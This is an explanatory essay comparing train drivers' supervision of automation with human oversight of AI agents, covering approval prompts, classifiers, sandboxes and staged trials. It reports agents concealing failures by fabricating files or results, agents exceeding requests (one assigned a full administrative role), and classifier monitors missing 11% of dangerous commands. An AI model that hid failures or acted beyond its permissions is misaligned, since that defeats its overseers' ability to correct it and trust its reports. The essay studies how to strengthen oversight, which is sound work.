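The Federal Railroad Administration sponsored a study of Trip Optimizer and positive train control, the American train protection system, in 2015 and 2016. In *Investigating Human-Automation Interaction and Human Error in the Locomotive Cab*, Sebok describes simulator sessions in which three professional drivers each covered a 17-mile route manually, then with one of the systems under a light workload, and then with one under a heavy workload. One driver repeated the last run, making ten sessions. Errors occurred in three of the ten, according to Trains' *FRA study sees issues with locomotive cab automation* (2022).

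When Trip Optimizer needs input on which track the train will take, it displays a message that becomes more urgent. If the driver still doesn't respond, it displays a prompt for manual control, and eventually the system times out. In one session, the driver noticed neither the request nor the system's switch to idle.

In another session, the driver had to stop before a level crossing so that the crew could protect it, but overshot by 370 feet (113 metres) on a long downhill stretch, although the display had shown the gradient and the conductor had given a reminder. In the third error, the driver misunderstood a speed restriction and averaged 58.4 mph over a 1.2-mile section with a limit of 45 mph.

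Only the missed request is clearly a failure of supervision. The overshoot and the speeding may have been ordinary driving mistakes, because automatic control was apparently off during both. Trip Optimizer left braking to a stop to the driver, and it normally keeps to the speed limits in its data. Having to switch between watching and driving could still have contributed to these two errors.

*Human Error Potential in Human Automation Interaction* (Sebok, 2020) describes the sessions as exploratory rather than controlled. With only three drivers, the sessions can show what kinds of error are possible but not how common those errors are. The study recommends more training for drivers, conductors and dispatchers, and more research into whether conductors can help by warning drivers about errors.

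The manufacturer's own study, *Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation Effectiveness in Rail* (Brooks, Subrahmaniyan and colleagues, 2017), had more participants. Eleven drivers from four large freight railways each drove simulated 65-mile trips manually, with Trip Optimizer, and with an enhanced version that also displayed upcoming signals, limited power to avoid catching up with the train ahead, and sounded the horn. Automatic control was on for 41% of the trip with the standard version and 66% with the enhanced one.

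In 3 to 6% of changes between manual and automatic control, drivers used Trip Optimizer outside the limits General Electric had designed it for. For example, some left automatic control on after passing a signal that required them to take over. At that rate, a driver who changes mode 20 times on a trip would exceed the limits about once. No train passed a stop signal as a result. Many of the cases coincided with radio calls or came near the start or end of a trip. According to Brooks and colleagues, none would have been possible if Trip Optimizer had been linked to positive train control.

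The drivers also took significantly longer to respond to a simple second task in the ten seconds before and after a change of mode. Brooks and colleagues describe these increases in workload as brief and fairly small when the driver chose when to switch, but a takeover forced by a fault could be much harder.

Another result suggests that automation doesn't always make people less attentive, and can free their attention for a task they expect to perform. Drivers had to report five faulty crossing gates on each trip, and detection improved by about 34% with automation. But the trips lasted only about an hour and a half, and drivers knew to look for faulty equipment, so the study doesn't show that they would notice an unexpected fault after months of uneventful supervision.

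### What the European report tested

The most recent railway evidence is in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues), published for Europe's Rail in March 2026. It covers GoA2, in which a driver supervises automatic train operation (ATO), and combines a review of earlier research, an analysis of drivers' tasks in Sweden, a Dutch simulation and a passenger survey.

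The simulation covered a busy line through Schiphol Airport. Seven drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers took part, in teams of one driver, two traffic controllers and one network controller. Traffic controllers set routes and talk to drivers, while network controllers change the timetable and cancel trains. Each team dealt with several late trains and then with two disruptions: a police intervention at Schiphol and a broken set of points. In the afternoon, the teams repeated both scenarios with every train running under ATO.

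Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7. These are the averages:

| Role | Late trains, no ATO | Late trains, ATO | Disruptions, no ATO | Disruptions, ATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Automating the driver's work increased the workload in the control centre. The increase was statistically significant when trains were late but not during the disruptions. Dutch traffic controllers normally handle a delay by changing when they set a train's route, without changing its planned times. Automatic train operation (ATO) follows the planned times, so network controllers had to change them in the traffic management system, which didn't detect or resolve conflicts between trains. The controllers considered this unacceptable for real operations.

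Participants always did the ATO sessions second and said the scenarios were easier because they had already seen them. This should have lowered their workload ratings, so the true increase may be larger. But they may also have been more tired by the afternoon, and faults in the simulator may have added work. The simulation also used an early version of the technology, so a better traffic management system might remove much of the extra work.

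It provides much less evidence about drivers. Only three of the seven drivers rated their workload for the ATO session with late trains. All seven were test drivers who had used ATO before, and each drove with it for only about an hour. The researchers couldn't simulate an incident because of technical limitations, and they left out all performance data because the sessions were interrupted. Nobody measured how quickly a driver noticed a fault or how well they took over.

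The report's conclusions still list slower reactions and loss of skill among the risks of GoA2 for drivers. It bases these on earlier research and on the Swedish analysis, which compared drivers' current tasks with those they would have under ATO. Dressler and colleagues say this analysis still needs checking through expert workshops or observation. The risks are plausible, but the Dutch simulation neither confirms nor rules them out.

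According to the Swedish analysis, the driver must take control if the train enters an area where ATO may not operate or if the system fails. If the driver doesn't, the emergency brakes come on, so an inattentive driver would cause an unplanned stop. The emergency braking protects against an unanswered takeover request, but not against a problem that ATO fails to detect, such as a person on the track.

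Dutch drivers wanted to know what ATO was about to do, especially when it would brake. Earlier tests by the main Dutch passenger company found that a lack of this information could lead drivers to intervene. Without it, a driver approaching a red signal can't tell whether ATO is about to brake or has missed the signal, and risks either overriding it needlessly or waiting too long. Drivers also worried that they could be blamed for ATO's errors. Dressler and colleagues recommend giving drivers more information, either on the ATO display or in another application.

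A report on another simulation by the same company raises the possibility of limiting ATO to set periods, because drivers may lose track of what is happening. It mentions tools to keep drivers involved when they use ATO for more than ten minutes at a time, but gives no evidence that ten minutes is the right limit. A pedal that the driver has to press regularly may not solve the problem, because it can confirm that the driver is awake but not that they understand what the train is doing.

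The report also recommends involving drivers and controllers in the design, training them before the system enters service, and testing whether they can cope when part of it fails. Dressler and colleagues want railways to assess whether staff and procedures are ready, as well as whether the technology works. They rated the technology in the simulation at level 5 on a nine-level readiness scale, but estimated that the controllers' side had reached only about level 3 on the equivalent scale for people.

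Drivers could also lose skill in using ATO. If few trains have it, a driver trained to supervise it may spend most of the year driving manually, then have to remember how it behaves. A company introducing ATO gradually would need to keep its drivers in practice at both jobs.

In the passenger survey, 83% of the 519 respondents preferred GoA2 or GoA3, which both keep a staff member on board who can reassure and help passengers. At GoA2, though, safety also depends on how well the driver keeps watching the line.

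### Does supervising AI agents make people worse at it?

A driver supervising a train may have too little to look at, but a software agent can produce plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to these agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using and supervising AI wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires.

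Parts of this argument have direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that the agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. The study shows how people supervise agents, but not that they were better at it before.

The evidence for loss of skill mostly concerns people who use AI to do a task, rather than people who supervise an agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, but that doesn't measure how many errors they would catch in someone else's essay. The colonoscopy study is more relevant because it measured performance on a real task, but it didn't involve supervising an agent either.

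The person who gives an agent a task is often the one who has to check its work. Someone who no longer writes code may gradually lose the knowledge needed to review it. Using agents could therefore plausibly make people worse at supervising them, but how much worse is unknown.

Mitchell and colleagues claim that supervising agents is tedious and hard to concentrate on, based partly on what developers say about their own work. These accounts help identify the problem, but they can't show how many more errors developers miss, because people's sense of their own awareness in the train simulator didn't match how quickly they responded.

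The most worrying claim is also the most speculative. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well, and the agent's developer treats approvals as a sign of success, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next supervisor would then be less likely to check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but don't measure it. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. That gives people less influence over the models, but it should also weaken this loop.

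An agent that could predict what its supervisor wouldn't check might also hide problems there. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files or results. Train drivers avoid this difficulty because they can compare what ATO does with the speedometer and the signals. Someone supervising an agent needs similar evidence from a source other than the agent, such as a record of the commands the agent ran.

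People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that supervisors get worse over time. A direct test, which Mitchell and colleagues don't report, would measure how many errors the same people catch before and after several months of supervising agents, and compare the results with those of colleagues who kept doing the work themselves.

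Some of their remedies are worth trying anyway because they need few resources. Regular practice without AI should help people keep their skills, and rotating staff limits how long anyone has to concentrate. Breaks and rotations also don't depend on tired people recognising that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking supervisors' behaviour, for instance whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

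### When to use an automatic safeguard instead

A supervisor can prevent harm only by noticing a fault, understanding it and responding before the harm occurs. The slowest responses matter more than the average. In the Volpe Center experiment, people under full automation took 22 seconds on average to respond to a loss of brake pressure, but one response took 78 seconds. At 300 km/h, a train travels 1.8 km in 22 seconds and 6.5 km in 78. If a fault became dangerous after 30 seconds, the average response would be fast enough, but the 78-second response would be 48 seconds too late.

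An automatic safeguard is better when harm could come that quickly, engineers can define the dangerous condition in advance, and there is a safe way to stop. Excessive speed on a railway meets all three criteria. So does leaving Trip Optimizer on past its design limits, where linking it to train protection would help more than extra training.

Safeguards can also help when there is more time. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 payments, of which 50 are wrong, and its supervisor stops 10 of the wrong ones. A rule that blocks payments to unfamiliar accounts might stop 30 of the wrong payments and delay 15 correct ones. The supervisor then has 955 payments to watch, of which 20 are wrong. If they still catch a fifth of the errors, the rule and the supervisor together stop 34 wrong payments instead of 10.

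But the supervisor's job has become harder. About one payment in 48 is now wrong, down from one in 20, and the remaining errors are those that no simple rule could identify. The supervisor may therefore catch less than a fifth of them. An organisation that adds a safeguard should measure the supervisor's performance again, because the earlier figure no longer applies.

The safeguard should also use different information from the system it checks. On the CSX train, a software fault removed a speed restriction from Trip Optimizer's screen, and a safeguard that read the same data would have missed the restriction too. A safeguard also works only while it is switched on, and the original automatic braking in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian was off.

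People are still needed where dangers are too varied to define in advance or a task has no safe stopping point, but a person appointed as supervisor may not be able to intervene. If tests show that supervisors miss serious faults and no safeguard can catch them, the organisation can restrict what the system may do or return it to an advisory role.

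## Choose an arrangement, test it and set the terms for changing it

At least six arrangements lie between plain advice and unsupervised action. They differ in which cases reach a person and in what happens if that person does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a case without recommending | Nothing changes | People are skilled and have time | Problems in unflagged cases |
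| Recommend only in selected cases | Nothing changes | Designers know where people go wrong | People take silence for approval |
| Divide cases between person and system | The system handles its share and the rest wait | The system can tell easy cases from hard ones | Hard cases that look easy |
| Approve each action | The system waits | Actions are few and easy to judge | Approval becomes a habit |
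| Act unless someone objects | The system acts | Waiting does more harm than acting | Nobody objects in time, or objecting becomes a habit |
| Act freely within fixed limits | The system acts, up to the limit | Engineers can define the danger | Harm inside the limits |

### Flag the case without recommending

A flag marks a decision as important but leaves people to work out the answer. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, compares flags with recommendations in chess, where the best programs play far better than any person. About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, the program showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments as critical. In the rest, they had no help.

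Both kinds of help were better than none. A recommended move improved the immediate decision more than a flag did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. After a flag, their later moves improved. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of recommendations from flags. Weaker players gained less from flags, since knowing that a position is critical doesn't help someone who can't find the right move.

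One participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the recommended moves, but laziness may not be the whole explanation. The best move can lead to a position that the player doesn't know how to handle. For a chess player who will get help only once, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) recommends the move with the best expected result given how that person will play afterwards, which may not be the move a perfect player would choose. A system that advises only occasionally should therefore recommend steps that people can follow up by themselves.

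Flags are a poor choice when people have no time to think, as when a pilot must change course to avoid a collision. They can also make people less careful about everything the system doesn't flag. A trial should measure both how many problems people miss in unflagged cases and how well they handle flagged ones.

### Advise only where advice helps

The most accurate system isn't necessarily the best adviser. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024, revised November 2026) demonstrated this with an invented hiring task. Each of 1,083 online participants judged 25 applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone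 who made the best use of either piece of information alone would have been right 76% of the time.

The most accurate algorithm recommended rejecting type A and hiring everyone else. It recommended hiring type E only because that type included enough good engineers to make hiring the better choice overall. But participants could recognise good engineers without help, so a "complementary" algorithm left engineers out of the calculation and recommended rejecting type E. Two other versions gave no recommendation for types B and C, where the participant's own information was more useful.

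| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2% |
| Most accurate algorithm, silent on B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary algorithm | 81.6% |
| Complementary algorithm, silent on B and C | 80.1% |

Participants using the most accurate algorithm did about as well as the algorithm alone, so involving them did not improve the results. Participants using any of the other three did significantly better than either participants or the algorithm alone. Results with the two complementary versions did not differ significantly.

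If the complementary algorithm had made the decisions itself, it would have been right less than 76% of the time, because it would have rejected good engineers of type E. So the version of a system that gives the best advice may be the wrong one to make the decisions. An organisation that moves a system from advising to acting directly may have to change its recommendations and test it again.

In this experiment, the designers knew exactly what participants knew. For other situations, McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule from the decisions people make without help. Suppose that hiring a bad applicant and missing a good one do equal harm. For each kind of applicant, the system should recommend hiring if more than half of those whom people rejected would have been good. It should recommend rejection if more than half of those whom people hired were bad, and otherwise stay silent. For example,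 if people rejected 40 applicants of one kind, the system should recommend hiring that kind if 26 of them would have been good, but not if only 15 would have been.

The threshold for recommending "hire" is the cost of a bad hire divided by the combined cost of a bad hire and a missed good one. If a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed good one, the threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

The rule assumes that people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation that would correct their mistake as one that would cause a mistake. It also assumes that they decide no worse when the system makes no recommendation. An organisation should test both assumptions, since people often follow wrong advice and may take the lack of a recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong. Applying the rule also requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers rarely find out.

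People also need to understand such a system. The participants had an explanation of their algorithm on the screen, yet 376 of the 961 who received recommendations got at least one question about it wrong. Among those 376, most differences between the designs were not significant.

### Divide the cases

Another option is for the system to decide some cases itself and leave the rest to a person. This was the most accurate design in the GPT-4o experiment, where the system decided the statements on which it had high confidence. The design needs a reliable way to tell which cases the system should decide. Software usually has to use the system's confidence for this, but a railway can also divide the work by location.

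*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to define boundaries one route at a time. A milestone is a point where a train's operating state changes, such as a platform edge that marks the change from cruising to approaching a station. The researchers, most of them from the University of York, argue that automation should be specific to a route, just as drivers have to learn a route before working on it.

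Researchers ran one route into Newcastle 25 times in a train simulator. A railway professional who knew the route set the weight of each measurement for each driving state. When the train is cruising, for instance, the speed limit matters more than acceleration. A program using these weights predicted the next use of power or brakes. Its accuracy during cruising was about 80%, compared with 65–75% for a program that weighted every measurement equally. The weighted program's accuracy reached about 90% when it also had the previous control inputs.

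Predicting a driver's next input doesn't show that a system can drive safely, and the researchers didn't test handing control between the driver and automatic train operation (ATO). Still, a train company could use milestones to write down where ATO may drive and where the driver must. Detecting the milestones is the difficult part. The simulator always had the train's exact position and state, and Hunter and colleagues call detection outside a simulator an open question. When they tried an image-recognition model with public railway data, it failed to detect signals 400 metres away, a distance a train at 125 mph covers in about seven seconds.

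Any division of cases between people and an AI system fails when a hard case looks easy, such as a fraudulent payment that resembles a routine one. An organisation can look for these failures by sending people a random sample of the cases that the system would normally decide. This also gives them some practice at the whole job.

### Approve each action

Coding agents often ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Most developers want at least this much control. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and didn't want AI in their work, and classified 1,535 responses by the most autonomy the developer would allow. In 74% of responses, the developer wanted to approve the AI's work before it took effect, or to give it an even smaller role. In another 10%, the developer would let the AI act unless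 someone vetoed it, and in 16%, the developer accepted full automation.

Developers accepted more autonomy for testing and security checks than for writing code, and much less for design and mentoring. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. Those who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less willing to let AI make the decisions, while those who found it demanding were more willing. Letting AI make decisions in demanding tasks could be risky, because its mistakes may be hard to spot. These are preferences inferred from short written answers at one company, so they don't show whether approval works.

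The evidence on approval is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so we would expect a high rate even from careful users. To test how people respond to a dangerous command, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command.

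The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, so fW, the share of wrong advice that people follow, was 86.4%. A classifier, a separate program that checks each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier let through, so requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking less often should therefore help, but not enough, because even early on they approved about five out of six.

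Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. The company doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the study, so we can't calculate how much its needless refusals would have hindered users. Its comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because users weren't randomly assigned to manual approval or the classifier, and they may have used them for different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

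Other research also suggests that approval becomes a habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could have produced the same trend. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found supervision more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand.

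Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Anthropic's command-line tool had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

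Approving a plan may make better use of people's judgement than approving each command. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, perhaps because plans contain choices they have opinions about. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that users catch dangerous plans, and an agent may depart from a plan after they approve it. An organisation that asks people to approve plans therefore also needs to limit what the agent can do while carrying them out.

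### Act unless someone objects

British railways have decades of experience with a system that acts unless a person stops it. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) uses magnets in the track, usually about 180 metres before a signal. If the signal is green, a bell or chime sounds in the cab. If it is yellow or red, a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within about two seconds. Pressing it silences the horn, and a yellow and black disc reminds the driver of the warning.

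The train stops if the driver does nothing, which protects passengers if the driver has collapsed but not if the driver presses the button without checking the signal. The horn is the same for yellow and red signals, and railways also use it for speed restrictions and some level crossings. Most warnings therefore don't require an immediate stop, and on a busy line a driver may acknowledge one after another.

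McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 British drivers for *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, and 155 (56%) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once, most of them only a few times. The researchers also had recordings of 11 warnings. In seven cases, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn sounded, presumably after seeing the magnet. In the other four, the driver took 0.60 seconds on average to respond. A fast response shows that the button press is weak evidence of what the driver has noticed, though it doesn't prove that the driver missed the signal, which may have been visible for some time.

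Incident data from 1996 to 2002 suggest that this matters. Drivers most often passed a red signal because they had failed to respond to an earlier caution. They had cancelled the warning correctly but misread the situation and didn't brake.

An Australian accident investigation, ATSB's *Signal passed at danger involving passenger train TE43* (2025), shows how it can happen. In May 2023, a Brisbane driver with about 25 years' experience acknowledged 20 warnings on the way to Fortitude Valley station. After leaving the station, the driver had a sneezing fit, acknowledged the warning for a red signal, and later couldn't remember doing so. The driver noticed the red light just before passing it, and the train stopped 64 metres beyond the signal, about 296 metres behind another train. ATSB concluded that the sneezing had probably impaired the driver and that the earlier warnings had probably also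 contributed.

British investigators (RAIB, 2008) had described a similar case near Didcot in August 2007, where a driver cancelled two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal. They thought the driver had also expected the signal to become less restrictive.

Queensland Rail, the train company in Brisbane, had responded to an earlier incident by making the horn louder and the sound for green signals quieter. The ATSB expected little benefit, because red still sounded the same as yellow. The company also required drivers to say aloud the signal's colour and what they intended to do. Speaking aloud could break the reflex, but only if drivers remember to do it. Queensland Rail's own investigation found that the driver hadn't done this before the red signal.

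McLeod and colleagues suggested removing unnecessary warnings. For example, where the speed limit rises and soon falls again, drivers get a warning about the reduction even though their trains may never reach the higher speed. Reducing the higher limit would make the warning unnecessary. For red signals, Queensland's long-term plan is to install the European Train Control System (ETCS), which brakes if the train is going too fast to stop in time, even if the driver has acknowledged a warning.

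With AWS, the system's default action is the safe one. An AI agent that sends a payment after ten minutes unless a manager objects has the opposite default, so the payment goes out even if the manager is too busy to check it. An optional veto is suitable when the action is easy to reverse, or when waiting would do more harm than a mistake. For irreversible actions, the system should do nothing until someone responds, and responding should require attention. For example, the manager could have to type the recipient's name from the invoice before a large payment.

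### Act freely within fixed limits

Another approach is to allow any action within set limits. Under ETCS, the driver or ATO can choose any speed up to the limit without asking for approval. Software engineers similarly use a sandbox to restrict an agent to certain files and network connections. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because engineers have to configure each new capability. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the configuration is correct.

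Even correct limits don't keep an agent to its task. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. A classifier can help by comparing an action with the request. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. But a classifier can miss things that a fixed limit would stop, as it did with 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. For the most serious harms, it makes sense to use both a classifier and fixed limits.

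This arrangement is close to what developers ask for when they consider giving agents more freedom. In 59% of the answers on this topic in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers asked for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. They mentioned reliability in two-thirds of the answers.

A limit also offers little protection if it is too easy to lift. In August 2006, a freight train passed a red signal at Purley, in south London, and the train protection system stopped it. According to RAIB's *Signal passed at danger, Purley* (2007), the driver immediately reset the equipment and continued without speaking to the signaller. RAIB (2021) describes a near miss between two passenger trains at Chalfont & Latimer station in June 2020, after another driver passed a red signal and reset the equipment without permission. The automatic brakes worked both times, but the drivers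 could reset the equipment on their own. A railway could prevent this by requiring a code from the signaller before the train can move again. Similarly, an AI agent shouldn't be able to change its own limits, and the person who wants the job finished shouldn't be the only one who can change them.

### Test in three stages

An organisation can begin by running the system alongside current practice without showing anyone its output. For example, a driver advisory system (DAS) can calculate its advice with the screen off while drivers work as usual. This shows how often the system is right and which cases it gets wrong, without affecting anyone. The trial also records the unassisted decisions needed for McLaughlin and Spiess's rule. As with overrides, another qualified person should independently decide a sample of the cases, including some where the driver and the DAS agree.

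Running a system with its output hidden from the people doing the work can't show where its own decisions would have led. If a DAS recommends 90 km/h and the driver holds 120, its next calculation starts from the position the driver has reached. The same problem arises when testing a software agent that takes fifty steps in a row, so engineers need to let it act in a copy of the real system.

In the second stage, the organisation tests the system as an adviser. It randomly chooses which people, shifts or journeys get the system's advice, and records each recommendation, each decision and the time it took. The trial measures how often people follow correct advice and whether results improve. The system may give too little wrong advice for the trial to measure how often people follow it.

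The third stage therefore plants errors in a simulator, because nobody should show a false speed limit to the driver of a real train. These should be real errors from the unseen run, planted rarely and without warning. Anthropic's study is a useful model because each tester saw only one dangerous command among ordinary ones, and no dangerous command ran.

A simulator can also show how good a system must be before it acts directly. *Evaluating Train Drivers' Performance to Inform the Development of Automatic Train Operation* (Cogan, Bosch and colleagues, 2025) describes simulator experiments with 43 participants that measured how quickly drivers reacted to objects on the track. The objects' size and contrast and the train's speed affected reaction times. A company could test an automatic detection system with the same objects at the same speeds and require it to do at least as well as the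 drivers did.

An AI system should be tested before deployment even when a person will approve its actions. Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026) propose such testing for AI agents in mining control rooms in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*. Their design also forbids any destructive action without human validation. They haven't yet evaluated the design in a controlled trial, and the results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the validation step needs its own test.

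### How many cases the test needs

The precision of fW depends on how many wrong recommendations people see, rather than on the total number. To estimate it to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a trial needs about

n = 1.96² × fW × (1 − fW) ÷ d²

independent cases of wrong advice. If fW is near 0.80 and the margin is 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, the trial needs about 4,900 recommendations to include that many. When 1% are wrong, it needs about 24,600. By contrast, an fR near 0.90 needs only 139 cases of right advice, which people would see within the first 150 or so recommendations.

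For a margin of 10 points, the trial would need only 62 wrong recommendations, or about 1,240 recommendations in total at a 5% error rate. The precision needed depends on the decision. With the other figures from the worked example, an fW of 0.80 means that advice is better than direct action if a wrong act is more than 9.5 times as bad as a needless override. If fW could be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.85, this break-even ratio could range from 7.6 to 12.7. An organisation that considers a wrong act 30 times as bad can already choose advice, but one that considers it 10 times as bad needs a larger trial.

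The cases also have to be independent, and several decisions by the same person are not. In a trial as large as the German field study, with 16 drivers and about 9,900 recommendations, a 5% error rate would produce 493 wrong recommendations, or about 31 per driver. Statisticians allow for similarity within a group by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per person and r is the correlation between one person's responses. Assuming r = 0.1, the 493 cases are equivalent to about 124 independent ones. The margin would be about 7 points, even though the trial had twice the 246 cases that the simple formula requires.

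Adding people therefore helps more than adding cases per person. In a simulator, 246 people who each see one planted error would give the 5-point margin. Showing ten errors to each of 25 people would cost less, but their answers would be less independent and they would soon expect errors.

### Write the terms down beforehand

Before seeing any trial results, the organisation should write down which results would lead it to widen the system's authority and which would lead it to withdraw that authority. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a project may find reasons to accept whatever the trial shows.

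Suppose a company approves each payment its AI agent proposes. It might agree to let the agent make payments under £500 to known suppliers without approval once it is 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these payments are wrong. No errors in a random sample of 300 such payments would meet this standard, as would three errors in 775. The company should choose one sample size in advance, because if it keeps sampling until the result looks good, the agent is more likely to pass by chance.

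Withdrawal needs a numerical threshold too. The company could check 200 random payments a week and return to approving each payment if it finds six or more errors. If the true error rate is still 1%, this would happen by chance about once in 60 weeks. If the rate has risen to 5%, the check would have a 94% chance of detecting it in any given week. Some events, such as a single payment above the limit, should trigger withdrawal on their own.

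The number of approvals is a poor basis for widening an AI system's authority. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that gains freedom as a developer consistently approves its actions. A developer who approves out of habit would give such an agent more freedom without checking its work. *Hedwig* has a better rule for withdrawing authority, which lets a developer revoke permission for one area of files or one type of change and leave the rest in place. A railway could likewise withdraw ATO from one section of line after a fault there.

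Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The most troublesome sessions therefore depend on the kind of check that testers performed badly. A user who gets a prompt after three blocked actions has more reason to look closely than the testers had, but the tester study didn't cover that situation.

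The terms should also list the changes that make earlier results out of date, such as a new version of the model, a new kind of case or less experienced staff. After any of these changes, the organisation should repeat at least the unseen run. If people still make or approve the decisions, it should also repeat the planted-error test. The terms should name who can change the system's authority. Anyone on duty should be able to reduce it at once, but increasing it should require the agreed test results and a second person's consent.
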